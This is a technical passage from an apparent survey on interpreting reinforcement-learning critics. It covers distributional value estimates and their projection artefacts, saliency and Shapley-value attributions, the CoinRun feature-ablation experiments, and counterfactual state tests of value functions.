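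Implicit quantile networks (IQN) take the quantile level $\tau$ as an extra input and output the return at that level. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, train them on randomly drawn levels, so a researcher can query any level afterwards. The resolution depends on network size and the amount of training rather than the number of outputs.

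Using too few quantiles can miss a rare, large loss. Suppose an action returns 10 with probability 0.97 and −100 with probability 0.03, for a mean of 6.7. With ten quantiles, the lowest is at the 5% level, so all ten equal 10 and the estimated mean is 10. With the 200 quantiles that QR-DQN used on Atari, six equal −100 and the mean is correct. *Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces bins and quantiles with a flow model, which learns to turn random noise into samples of the return. The method uses the model's estimate of the return's variance to identify which transitions the agent should learn more accurately.

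An agent may not avoid a risk that appears in the chart. C51 and QR-DQN choose actions by the mean alone, so they are indifferent between a certain 10 and the coin toss in C. IQN agents can also use the mean, or they can give more weight to some quantile levels. An agent that averages only the lowest quarter of the quantiles would value C at 0.

### A backup by hand

The three-state chain with rewards 0, 0 and 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$ is deterministic, so its returns are exactly 8.1, 9 and 10. Suppose a C51-style critic has only three bins, at 0, 5 and 10.

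The third state's distribution is correct, with all its probability on 10. To update the second state, the algorithm discounts this return to 9, but no bin exists there. The projection step divides the probability between the two neighbouring bins. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, write the shares for a return $y$ between bins $z_i$ and $z_{i+1}$ as

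$$\frac{z_{i+1}-y}{z_{i+1}-z_i} \ \text{ to } z_i, \qquad \frac{y-z_i}{z_{i+1}-z_i} \ \text{ to } z_{i+1}$$

For $y = 9$, the bin at 5 gets a share of 0.2 and the bin at 10 gets 0.8. For the first state, the algorithm discounts these bins to 4.5 and 9. The 0.2 at 4.5 splits into 0.02 at 0 and 0.18 at 5. The 0.8 at 9 splits into 0.16 at 5 and 0.64 at 10.

| State | True return | Probability of 0 | Probability of 5 | Probability of 10 | Mean | Standard deviation |
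|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 9 | 2.0 |
| First | 8.1 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

The means are right, but the chart for the first state shows a 2% chance of earning nothing and a standard deviation of 2.6, both caused entirely by the projection. In their IQN paper, Dabney and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which C51 preserves the mean but overestimates the variance. The mean is also wrong if returns fall outside the range of the bins, because the projection moves them to the nearest end bin. Quantile methods have no bins to project onto, so on this chain every quantile would converge to the exact return.

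Finer bins reduce the artefact. Projecting a single return $y$ onto the neighbouring bins $z_i$ and $z_{i+1}$ adds a variance of $(y-z_i)(z_{i+1}-y)$, which is at most a quarter of the squared bin width. C51's bins on Atari are 0.4 apart, so each backup adds at most 0.04. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the additions over a long episode sum to at most $0.04/(1-0.99^2) \approx 2$, which is a standard deviation of about 1.4 on a scale only 20 wide.

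### What two modes can mean

States C and E have the same return distribution, but their distributions for each action differ. In E, one action gives a single spike at 20 and the other a single spike at 0, while in C every action gives both spikes.

This removes only the randomness of the first action. In a state that always leads to E, every action's return distribution can have two modes, because the policy has not yet made the choice that separates them. To find the cause, a researcher can run many rollouts from the state, sort them into high and low returns, and look for the step where the two groups diverge. The environment caused the split if the same action in the same state led to different results, and the policy caused it if the agent took different actions.

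The learned distribution also depends on the training target. C51 and QR-DQN use the greedy action at the next state in their targets, so they would show a single mode at 18 for the state before E. A critic whose target samples the next action from the policy would show modes at 18 and 0.

Greedy targets cause another problem when actions tie for the highest mean return. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain 0 and an even chance of +1 or −1. Both have a mean of 0, so the learning algorithm may switch between them from one update to the next. The preceding state's distribution then alternates between one spike and two, while its mean stays the same. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the means converge to the optimal values, but show with examples like this one that the distributions need not converge. A mode that appears at only one checkpoint may come from such a tie.

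### The distributions from Atari

In one frame of Space Invaders, Bellemare and colleagues found that three actions that press the fire button led the agent to fire too early and eventually lose. The distributions for these actions put significant probability on 0, the return once the game is over. The safe actions had distributions similar to each other, with moving left slightly ahead. In Seaquest, they show frames in which the agent first might hit a fish and then certainly will. They conclude that the algorithm represents losing and surviving as separate outcomes, whereas an ordinary critic would average them into a return that never happens.

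Because the games are deterministic, the researchers expected the probability to concentrate on one or two returns, but many distributions looked close to a bell curve. They attribute this to the discretization, an explanation consistent with the calculation above.

In Pong, by contrast, the spread came from missing information, even though the game itself follows fixed rules. Over five consecutive frames, the distribution had two modes, which Bellemare and colleagues interpret as a reward that may or may not have arrived yet. The reward's exact timing depends on internal registers of the game that the agent can't observe. The agent's input also doesn't include past rewards, so it can't drop the prediction once the reward has come.

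Bellemare and colleagues chose these frames as interesting illustrations, and they call their evidence for the importance of distributions anecdotal. They made a measured comparison on Cliff Walk, a small grid task, using 10,000 rollouts from each state. On this task, the binned method captured the variance of the true returns much more accurately than an alternative trained on a different loss. The interpretation of the Space Invaders frame could be tested in the same way, by restoring the game to that frame, forcing each action in turn and counting how often the agent then earns nothing.

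### Spread is not a lack of data

Both Bellemare and colleagues and Dabney and colleagues, in the QR-DQN paper, stress that a return distribution describes the randomness of the returns, not uncertainty about the estimate. A wide distribution does not by itself mean that the critic's estimate is uncertain. The loss trains the critic to match the frequencies of the sampled targets, but does not measure how many samples there were.

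Suppose a critic has been trained on two visits to state C, and both tosses gave 20. The distribution that best fits these data has all its probability on 20 and no spread. After a thousand tosses, the best fit has about half its probability on 20 and half on 0, so the additional data have increased the spread.

Measuring the uncertainty caused by limited data takes a second calculation, such as training several critics on resampled data and comparing their distributions. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs confidence sets for features of the return distribution and tests them in 1,000 simulations. Their coverage approached the intended 95% as the data grew. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the sampling error of learned quantiles, which it describes as poorly understood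 until now.

### Checking a distribution against rollouts

The rollout test for values also works for distributions if the researcher keeps the individual returns instead of averaging them. A simple check is coverage, the share of returns that fall between the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles. This should be about 900 of 1,000 returns, with a standard error of about 9. Pooling over states can hide errors, since 100% coverage in half of the states and 80% in the other half also averages 90%.

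When a few returns are very common, coverage can differ from $\tau$ even if the quantile is correct. In C, the correct 10% quantile is 0, yet half of all returns are at or below 0. A quantile is correct if the share of returns strictly below it is at most $\tau$ and the share at or below it is at least $\tau$.

Another option is to compare the whole curves using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the area between two cumulative distributions, in the same units as the return. Dabney and colleagues used it on a windy grid with two rooms, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. They compared 32 learned quantiles at the start state with the returns from 1,000 rollouts, and the distance fell during training. The measured returns had several modes. Since the return is $0.99^k$ for an arrival after $k$ steps, each mode corresponds to a typical arrival time. A mode at 0.74 would mean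 about 30 steps, and one at 0.55 about 60.

Tail errors need a separate check because they contribute little to the total area. They also take many rollouts to measure. Of 1,000 returns, only about 10 should fall below the 1% quantile, with a standard error of about 3, so an estimate that is off by a third could easily go unnoticed.

A quantile network that predicts each quantile separately may place the 40% quantile below the 30% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. You can detect this error, called crossing, without rollouts. Sorting the outputs makes the chart look valid but doesn't remove the estimation error that caused the crossing. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) builds the correct order into the network, which prevents crossing, but the quantiles can still be too close together or too far apart.

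Conformal prediction can partly fix this by using held-out data to adjust a model's intervals until they cover the intended share of outcomes. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) applies it to intervals from a network with 20 quantiles, with a coverage target of 90%. The adjusted intervals consistently did better than intervals from a smoothed density estimate, even when the density came from rollouts of the policy itself. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) warns that the coverage guarantee assumes the data are sufficiently similar throughout, which may not hold in reinforcement learning.

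### Histograms that are not return distributions

Some critics output a histogram but never learn the return distribution. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, train value networks by classification because it works better than squared error in large networks. Their preferred method, HL-Gauss, first computes the ordinary target, a single number $y = r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. It then spreads this number over bins of width $w$ with a normal distribution:

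$$p_i = \Phi\Big(\frac{z_i + w/2 - y}{\sigma}\Big) - \Phi\Big(\frac{z_i - w/2 - y}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Farebrother and colleagues usually set $\sigma$ to $0.75w$. A simpler method, two-hot, represents the number by splitting probability between the two nearest bins in the same proportions as the C51 projection.

For the state that always leads to C, the return is 18 or 0. With bins 2 apart, the three training targets are:

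| Bin | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HL-Gauss | 0 | 0.004 | 0.087 | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.087 | 0.004 | 0 |

All three have a mean of 9. Someone who reads the HL-Gauss histogram as a forecast would conclude that the agent will almost certainly earn between 5 and 13, but its return never falls in that range. The width of the hump comes from $\sigma$, a setting chosen for training.

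The histogram can have more than one hump. In C, the episode ends after the toss, so the targets are 20 and 0, and the network learns a hump near each. HL-Gauss critics therefore show randomness in the next step's target but average out everything beyond it. The training code shows which kind of critic it is, because C51 moves the probability in every bin of the next state's distribution, while HL-Gauss first reduces that distribution to its mean.

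In 2017 DeepMind attributed much of C51's success to the agent's ability to model its own randomness. Farebrother and colleagues later found that HL-Gauss outscored C51 across 60 Atari games, which suggests that the classification loss matters more than the return distribution. However, *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) had concluded that a better-behaved loss can't fully explain why distributional agents do well. Whichever explanation is right, a high score from C51 is weak evidence that its distributions are accurate.

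### Which futures make up a mode

Even an accurate return distribution doesn't show what happens in each mode. Splitting the return by time, as Towers and colleagues do, doesn't show this either, because it averages over the modes.

One remedy is to learn a joint distribution over several reward components. Suppose treasure is worth 20 or 10 and damage is 0 or −10, each with equal probability. If damage comes only with the small treasure, the total is 20 or 0, and the agent is hurt in the low mode. If damage comes only with the large treasure, the total is always 10. The separate distributions for treasure and damage are the same in both cases, so only the joint distribution shows which combination of treasure and damage produces each mode.

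The same approach works for future states. The successor representation stores expected visits, but each future has its own discounted visits, and multiplying these by the rewards gives that future's return. Wiltzer and colleagues call the distribution of these visits the distributional successor measure. By sampling from it, a researcher could see which states the agent visits in the futures that produce each mode of the return distribution. It would also distinguish the two states in the chest-and-key example, which have the same expected features.

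Joint distributions are harder to learn, and a correct mean doesn't show that the distribution was learned correctly. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) compares several training objectives with rollouts on a simple chain. One objective could produce a degenerate distribution even though its predicted mean was comparable to the means from objectives that fitted the returns well.

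## Attributing a value estimate to input features

A return distribution or a chart of reward components describes the future a critic predicts, but doesn't show which parts of the current input led to that prediction. A critic that outputs 10 might be responding to a treasure on the screen, the score display or the colour of the background. Attribution methods divide the output among parts of the input, such as pixels, image regions or named variables. They work on a critic that is already trained, whereas component values and successor features usually require training a new one.

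### Blurring one region at a time

The simplest approach is to alter part of the input and see how far the value moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this with agents that play Atari games from frames of 80 by 80 pixels. To test one location, they blend the frame $I$ with a blurred copy $A$ of itself:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

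Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask $M$ is largest at the chosen location and fades out over several pixels. The saliency of that location for the critic is half the squared change in value:

$$S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

Repeating the blur at every fifth pixel in each direction gives a map of 256 locations. Blurring a region mainly makes it less certain where things are. Painting a grey square over it would be simpler, but would add new edges and colours to the image.

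In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the brick wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic's map was nearly empty until shortly before the tunnelling began. Twenty frames later it covered the far left of the wall, and it stayed there for the next 70 frames. The researchers had expected possible tunnel sites to stand out from early in the game.

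These maps have three limitations. Squaring removes the sign, so a coin that adds 2 to the value and an enemy that subtracts 2 both score 2. The method blurs only the current frame, and these agents have memory, so a low score may mean that the network already has the information from earlier frames. Blurring one region at a time also misses redundancy. If either of two visible coins is enough for a value of 10, blurring either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero.

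### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, which Lin and colleagues used to compare two actions, can also attribute a single value to the input. The straight line then runs from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + u\,(x - x')\big)\,du, \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = V(x) - V(x')$$

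These attributions keep their signs, and they divide the difference from the baseline's value, not the value itself.

The choice of baseline can change the attributions. Suppose a critic computes $V = 10kc$, where $k$ is 1 if the agent holds a key and $c$ is 1 if a chest is in view. Both are 1 in the current state. If the baseline has no key and no chest, the key and the chest get 5 each. If the baseline has a key but no chest, the chest gets all 10, because the key is the same in the baseline and the current state. For the same reason, an all-black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, even if they depict a pit that the agent is about to fall into.

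### Shapley values when features matter only together

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. For a critic, the members are the $n$ features in the set $F$, and $v(C)$ is the output when the critic has only the features in $C$. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over every order in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

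The Shapley values add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$. Two features get equal credit if they have the same effect when added to any combination of the others, and a feature that never has an effect gets none. When a critic's estimate is a sum of components, such as treasure and damage, each feature's attributions for the components add up to its attribution for the total. No other way of dividing the credit meets all four conditions.

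In the key-and-chest example, if features not yet added are treated as absent, the first feature added contributes 0 to the critic's output and the second contributes 10. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets an attribution of 5. A common alternative is to average the critic's output over the states that match the features added so far. The table assumes that each feature is present in half of all states.

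| Features available | Missing means absent | Averaged, features independent | Averaged, features always found together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Key only | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Chest only | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value of each | 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |

The three columns use the same critic and state and differ only in how they treat missing features. A published Shapley value therefore means little without a description of that treatment.

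The last column also doesn't reliably show whether the network uses a feature. Suppose a second critic ignores chests and outputs 10 whenever the agent holds a key. If keys and chests always occur together, the two critics agree in every real state, so averaging over matching states gives the chest 2.5 in both. Drawing the missing features independently of the available ones correctly gives the second critic's key 5 and its chest 0, but it requires running the critic on a key without a chest, which never occurs. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) mainly average over matching states because they consider outputs for impossible states uninterpretable. Someone who wants to know which inputs the network uses has good reason to draw the missing features independently instead.

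### Object detectors in a CoinRun agent

Pixel attributions show where the critic is sensitive but not what it detects there. In 2020, researchers addressed this by attributing the value to a hidden layer. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which it must avoid enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end. They trained the agent with PPO for about two billion steps on single 64×64-pixel images, with its velocity painted into one corner. The coin is the only reward and $\gamma$ is 0.999, so the value is in effect a discounted probability of finishing the level.

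The network has five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. The researchers took the activations $a$ of the third and treated the rest of the network as a function $F$, so that $V(x) = F(a)$. With all activations at zero as the baseline, the attribution is

$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(u\,a)\,du \odot a$$

and its entries add up to $V(x) - F(0)$. Each entry belongs to one image position and one of 32 channels.

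To reduce the channels to a few readable features, the researchers computed these attributions for several thousand frames and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by combining a small number of patterns. Since attributions can be negative, they entered the positive and negative parts as separate rows. Each pattern is a weighted combination of channels, usually dominated by one. They looked at the image patches that activated each pattern most strongly and found detectors for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Factorizing the activations instead worked less well, because activations don't show whether a feature affects the value.

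The resulting display colours each object by type and shows whether it raises or lowers the value. The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually explain the failures they examined. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in the air. The agent had no memory, so it drifted too far right and hit the buzzsaw when it reappeared. In another, the agent fell short after jumping towards a platform that then moved below the edge of the screen.

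"Understanding RL Vision" searched for errors in the value function by looking for steps with unusually high or low advantage estimates. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because the coin detector responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw detector responded to the agent, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background. Each error lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

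Some attributions had the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had both positive and negative attribution at neighbouring positions. The researchers suspect that correlated features are the cause. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, a critic can add 2% to its value estimate there by giving 1% to each, or by giving 3% to coins and −1% to walls. So a negative attribution for a wall doesn't necessarily mean that walls are bad for the agent.

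### Blinding the agent to one hazard

To check the detectors, the researchers removed them one at a time. If $v$ is the direction of a feature among the channels, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

deletes the part of any activation that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest. They built $P$ into the weights of the next layer and ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

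| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly increased failures from the hazard it targeted. The increase for enemies moving right may be a side effect, since enemies can turn around. The first edit was incomplete, because it raised buzzsaw failures by only about 12 percentage points, while making buzzsaws invisible raised them by about 32 (last row). Repeating the procedure achieved at most about 50% blindness to buzzsaws without damaging other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

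This is much stronger evidence than a convincing picture, but it is evidence about the policy, because the experiment counted collisions. The policy and the value function share every layer except the last, and the experiment shows that features found through the value function also guide the agent's actions. Measuring how much the value estimate changes after each edit would test the claim about the critic directly.

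### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers found interpretable features mainly in the third layer, which locates objects, and CoinRun randomizes where objects are placed. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually develop interpretable features for something, such as objects, if and only if its training data vary enough in that respect. They reason that a network has to learn general features when it can't memorize the situations it encounters.

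They tested the idea by training agents on different numbers of levels, twice for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable. The figures below are averages over both agents and, for interpretability, both judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
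| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All of these agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly through each level and the attributions fell on irrelevant background objects. This suggests that the critic had memorized how much time remained, which is the kind of shortcut the elapsed-time baseline is meant to detect.

The ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value curve, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven. Even so, the results suggest that attribution maps are harder to interpret when the critic was trained on a few fixed levels.

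### Saliency methods for states and for actions

Many methods can produce a saliency map of a critic. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five of them on DQN agents for four games. Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square of the image at a time. Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method described above. RISE applies many random masks and averages the results, while LIME fits a simple model to the effects of deleting image segments. SARFA identifies changes specific to the chosen action.

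Their main test begins with a fully obscured frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They measured the recovery of the chosen action's Q-value, as a stand-in for the state's value, and separately the recovery of its advantage. Higher is better in the table, which shows results for two games with black as the covering colour, averaged over 1,000 states each.

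| Method | Pac-Man, state value | Pac-Man, advantage | Frostbite, state value | Frostbite, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 | 1.23 | 5.65 | 0.59 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 2.40 | 0.25 |
| LIME, best of three versions | 2.83 | 0.94 | 5.12 | 0.28 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.22 |
| Random ranking | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

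Huber and colleagues conclude that Occlusion Sensitivity and RISE suit state values and that SARFA suits action values. Breakout was an exception, with LIME doing best on most measures. The score display, for example, is a good indicator of a state's value but doesn't help to choose between actions. SARFA didn't highlight it in any map they examined, while the other methods regularly did. A SARFA map could therefore miss a critic's reliance on the score.

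These rankings depend heavily on how the test obscures the image. When the test used random noise instead of black, the state-value score of Occlusion Sensitivity on Pac-Man fell to 0.54, below the 0.85 of a random ranking. Making the map with grey squares brought the score back up to 2.98, but that map did poorly when the test used black. A map made with black squares shows how sensitive the critic is to black squares, which may differ from how much it relies on what they cover.

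A second test randomized the network's weights layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A faithful map should change a lot, because the network no longer computes the same thing. Noise Sensitivity maps changed little when only the output layer was randomized, because the formula combines the changes in all actions' outputs. Measuring only the chosen action's output largely fixed the problem. A PPO critic has a single output, so its maps shouldn't have this fault.

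### Variables that are not in the image

An image map can't show what a critic remembers or what it learns from inputs outside the image. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024) combines integrated gradients with regression to cover both. The paper's PPO agents search a simulated field for food. Each agent has a satiety level between 0 and 100 that falls steadily, and the reward at every frame equals that level. Nourishing food raises it, poison lowers it, and the agent dies when it reaches 0.

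In all four agent designs, integrated gradients attributed the critic's value estimate to several food objects at once. The attribution maps looked similar across designs, but the value estimates behaved differently over time. Sokoloski and colleagues then used 100,000 frames to predict each critic's output from two known variables, the current satiety and the time until the agent next ate.

In agents with neither memory nor a satiety input, satiety did not predict the value, as expected, but the time until the next meal predicted it well. In agents with a satiety input but no memory, the two variables together explained about three-quarters of the variance in the value. Satiety also predicted the value in agents with memory but no satiety input, so these agents must have kept some estimate of how recently they had eaten.

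In agents with memory, the two variables explained only a moderate share of the variance. Sokoloski and colleagues conclude that other task-relevant variables drive these critics. That is plausible, but the regression was linear, so some of the unexplained variance could come from nonlinear effects of the same two variables. A critic also can't observe the time until the next meal. It presumably responds to visible food nearby, and the regression alone can't separate that from anything else that predicts a meal.

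### Explaining a prediction is not explaining performance

An accurate attribution of the critic's estimate can still mislead someone about the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) illustrates this with a small grid in which the goal lies above two rows of squares. Each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns a further 10, and moving north is always best. The return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the row above, and the agent spends equal time in each, so the predicted return without coordinates is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8, which gives the row a Shapley value of −0.5. But an agent that didn't know its row would still go north and earn 8, so knowing the row doesn't change the return it achieves.

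A feature can also get zero attribution even though the player needs it to choose a good action. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so a correct critic outputs 0 in every position they reach, and every square gets a Shapley value of 0. But if the opponent has two marks in a line, a player that can't see them may lose by failing to block the line.

The reason is that $v(C)$ for a value function hides features from the predictor while the agent continues to see everything. To explain performance, Beechey and colleagues hide the features from the agent instead:

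$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad \mu = \begin{cases} \pi_C & \text{in state } s \\ \pi & \text{in every other state} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_C$ averages the agent's policy over the states that match the available features. The Shapley values divide the change in the agent's actual return among the features. In the noughts-and-crosses position, the opponent's two marks receive the most credit.

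Their 2025 paper distinguishes three things to explain: behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Its example is a car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right, but turning left leads to an equally short route. At the second junction, the sign points left, and turning right takes the car off the map. The car receives a reward of −1 for each turn and +10 for arriving.

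| Junction | Quantity explained | Without the sign | With the sign | Credit to direction | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Chance of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| First | Actual return | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Chance of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Second | Actual return | 4 | 9 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
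| Second | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Direction and distance get equal credit because either one alone identifies the junction. The first sign determines the turn and lowers the prediction, but it has no effect on the return.

A feature can also help the agent act while lowering its predicted return. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue gets positive credit for behaviour and for the actual return because it helps the agent choose the next guess. It gets strongly negative credit for the predicted return because it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of zero would have left only one.

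In 2023, Beechey and colleagues presented the Shapley values of a value function mainly as a mistake in earlier work. The 2025 version treats predictions as legitimate to explain, as long as nobody confuses them with outcomes. Explaining the prediction is the right approach for someone who wants to know what a critic's estimate is based on, but it doesn't show whether the agent needs a feature or would do better without it.

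### Approximating Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values requires the output for every subset of features, and each output is an average over many states. A small Minesweeper board with 16 squares has 65,536 subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which uses neural networks to approximate both the average over states and the sum over subsets.

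The first network sees a state with some features masked and learns to predict the critic's full output. Many states look the same after masking, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is exactly the $v(C)$ that the calculation needs. The second network outputs a contribution $\hat\phi_i$ for every feature at once. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,C}\Big[\Big(v_s(C) - v_s(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\phi_i(s)\Big)^2\Big]$$

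over states that the policy visits and over random subsets, which the algorithm draws with probabilities that match the Shapley weights. A final step divides any remaining difference equally among the features, so that the contributions add up to the right total.

Beechey and Şimşek prove that the second network's corrected outputs are exact if the network is flexible enough, its training finds the best solution and the $v(C)$ values it learns from are correct. Real networks will fall short of these conditions. Once the networks are trained, explaining a new state takes a single pass, and they can keep learning as the policy changes. The final correction makes the contributions add up to the right total even when the individual contributions are wrong. On a small problem, a researcher can check the individual contributions against exact Shapley values.

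### Testing what a map suggests

A saliency map shows which parts of the input an output is sensitive to, and people then infer why. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen objected that researchers often present these inferences as findings without testing them. Beechey and colleagues likewise warned in 2023 that any hypothesis about why a feature received its credit needs separate testing. Atrey and colleagues tested hypotheses drawn from saliency maps experimentally, though Huber and colleagues point out that these tests still relied on people inspecting the maps.

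Researchers can test each interpretation by using it to predict how the value estimate will change when the input is altered. If the Breakout critic responds to the tunnel, filling only the tunnel with bricks should lower the estimate. If it responds to tunnels in general, moving the tunnel to the right side of the wall should make little difference, as long as rollouts confirm that the true value is similar there.

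The predicted change doesn't have to equal the attribution. In the key and chest example, the key gets a credit of 5, but removing it lowers the value by 10.

The CoinRun error, in which the critic seemed to have detected the agent as a buzzsaw, would be easy to test this way. A researcher could recolour the agent beige or green, which the game also uses for it, and run the critic on that frame again. If the explanation is right, the value should rise from 85% to about 94%. If it stays at 85%, something else in the frame caused the drop, however strongly the map highlighted the agent.

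## Testing a critic with counterfactual states and concepts

A counterfactual state differs from a real state in one chosen respect. Recolouring the agent in one CoinRun frame, for example, would test one explanation of the critic's value for that frame. To support a general claim about the critic, a researcher has to make the same edit in many states and count how often the value changes as predicted.

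### From a hypothesis to a success rate

The test starts from a hypothesis that predicts an order, for example that the critic gives a higher value to a visible diamond when the agent has the tool to mine it. The researcher selects suitable states, makes several versions of each by changing only the diamond and the tool, and decides in advance which version should have the highest value. Naderi and colleagues call this an expected ordering. If $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the versions of a state $s$, listed from the lowest expected value to the highest, the success rate over a set of $N$ states is

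$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \mathbb{1}\big[V_\phi(s_1) < V_\phi(s_2) < \dots < V_\phi(s_m)\big]$$

The expected order comes from a person's knowledge of the rules, so it can be wrong. If the simulator can load the edited states, rollouts under the frozen policy give the correct order and show how large the differences should be.

### Edited and generated states

Crafter suits this method because its states are lists of symbols for the visible map squares, the inventory and the agent's health, food, water and energy. Changing one symbol leaves the others unchanged. Atari frames are harder to edit because deleting an enemy, for example, leaves a gap in the image that has to be filled.

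One solution is to train a network to generate the altered frame. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) did this in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* to look for the smallest change to a frame that makes an agent choose a different action. Their generator rebuilds a frame from the agent's action probabilities and an encoding of everything else in the frame, so changing the probabilities changes the picture. In one Space Invaders example, the altered frame has one fewer enemy, and the agent moves right instead of moving left and shooting. Olson and colleagues used only the policy network, but they suggest applying similar ideas to the value network.

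A generator may change more than the researcher intended. In a Ms. Pacman example from *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (2025), Olson's method removed Ms. Pacman from the frame, while the method from *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) kept her and placed her safely on the left of the map. If a critic gave the frame without her a lower value than the original, the researcher couldn't tell whether the intended edit or her absence caused the drop.

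In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) started with a chosen value and searched for states to which the agent assigns it. They trained a generator on 10,000 frames and adjusted its input until the agent's estimate was as high or as low as possible. In Seaquest, the frames that maximised each action's value often showed a submarine almost out of oxygen, even for actions other than going up for air. Rollouts confirmed that suffocation was this agent's main cause of death.

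They also trained a driving agent among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully. The generated scenes with a low expected return included other cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. When the researchers moved the agent to a simulation with distracted pedestrians, it ran them over.

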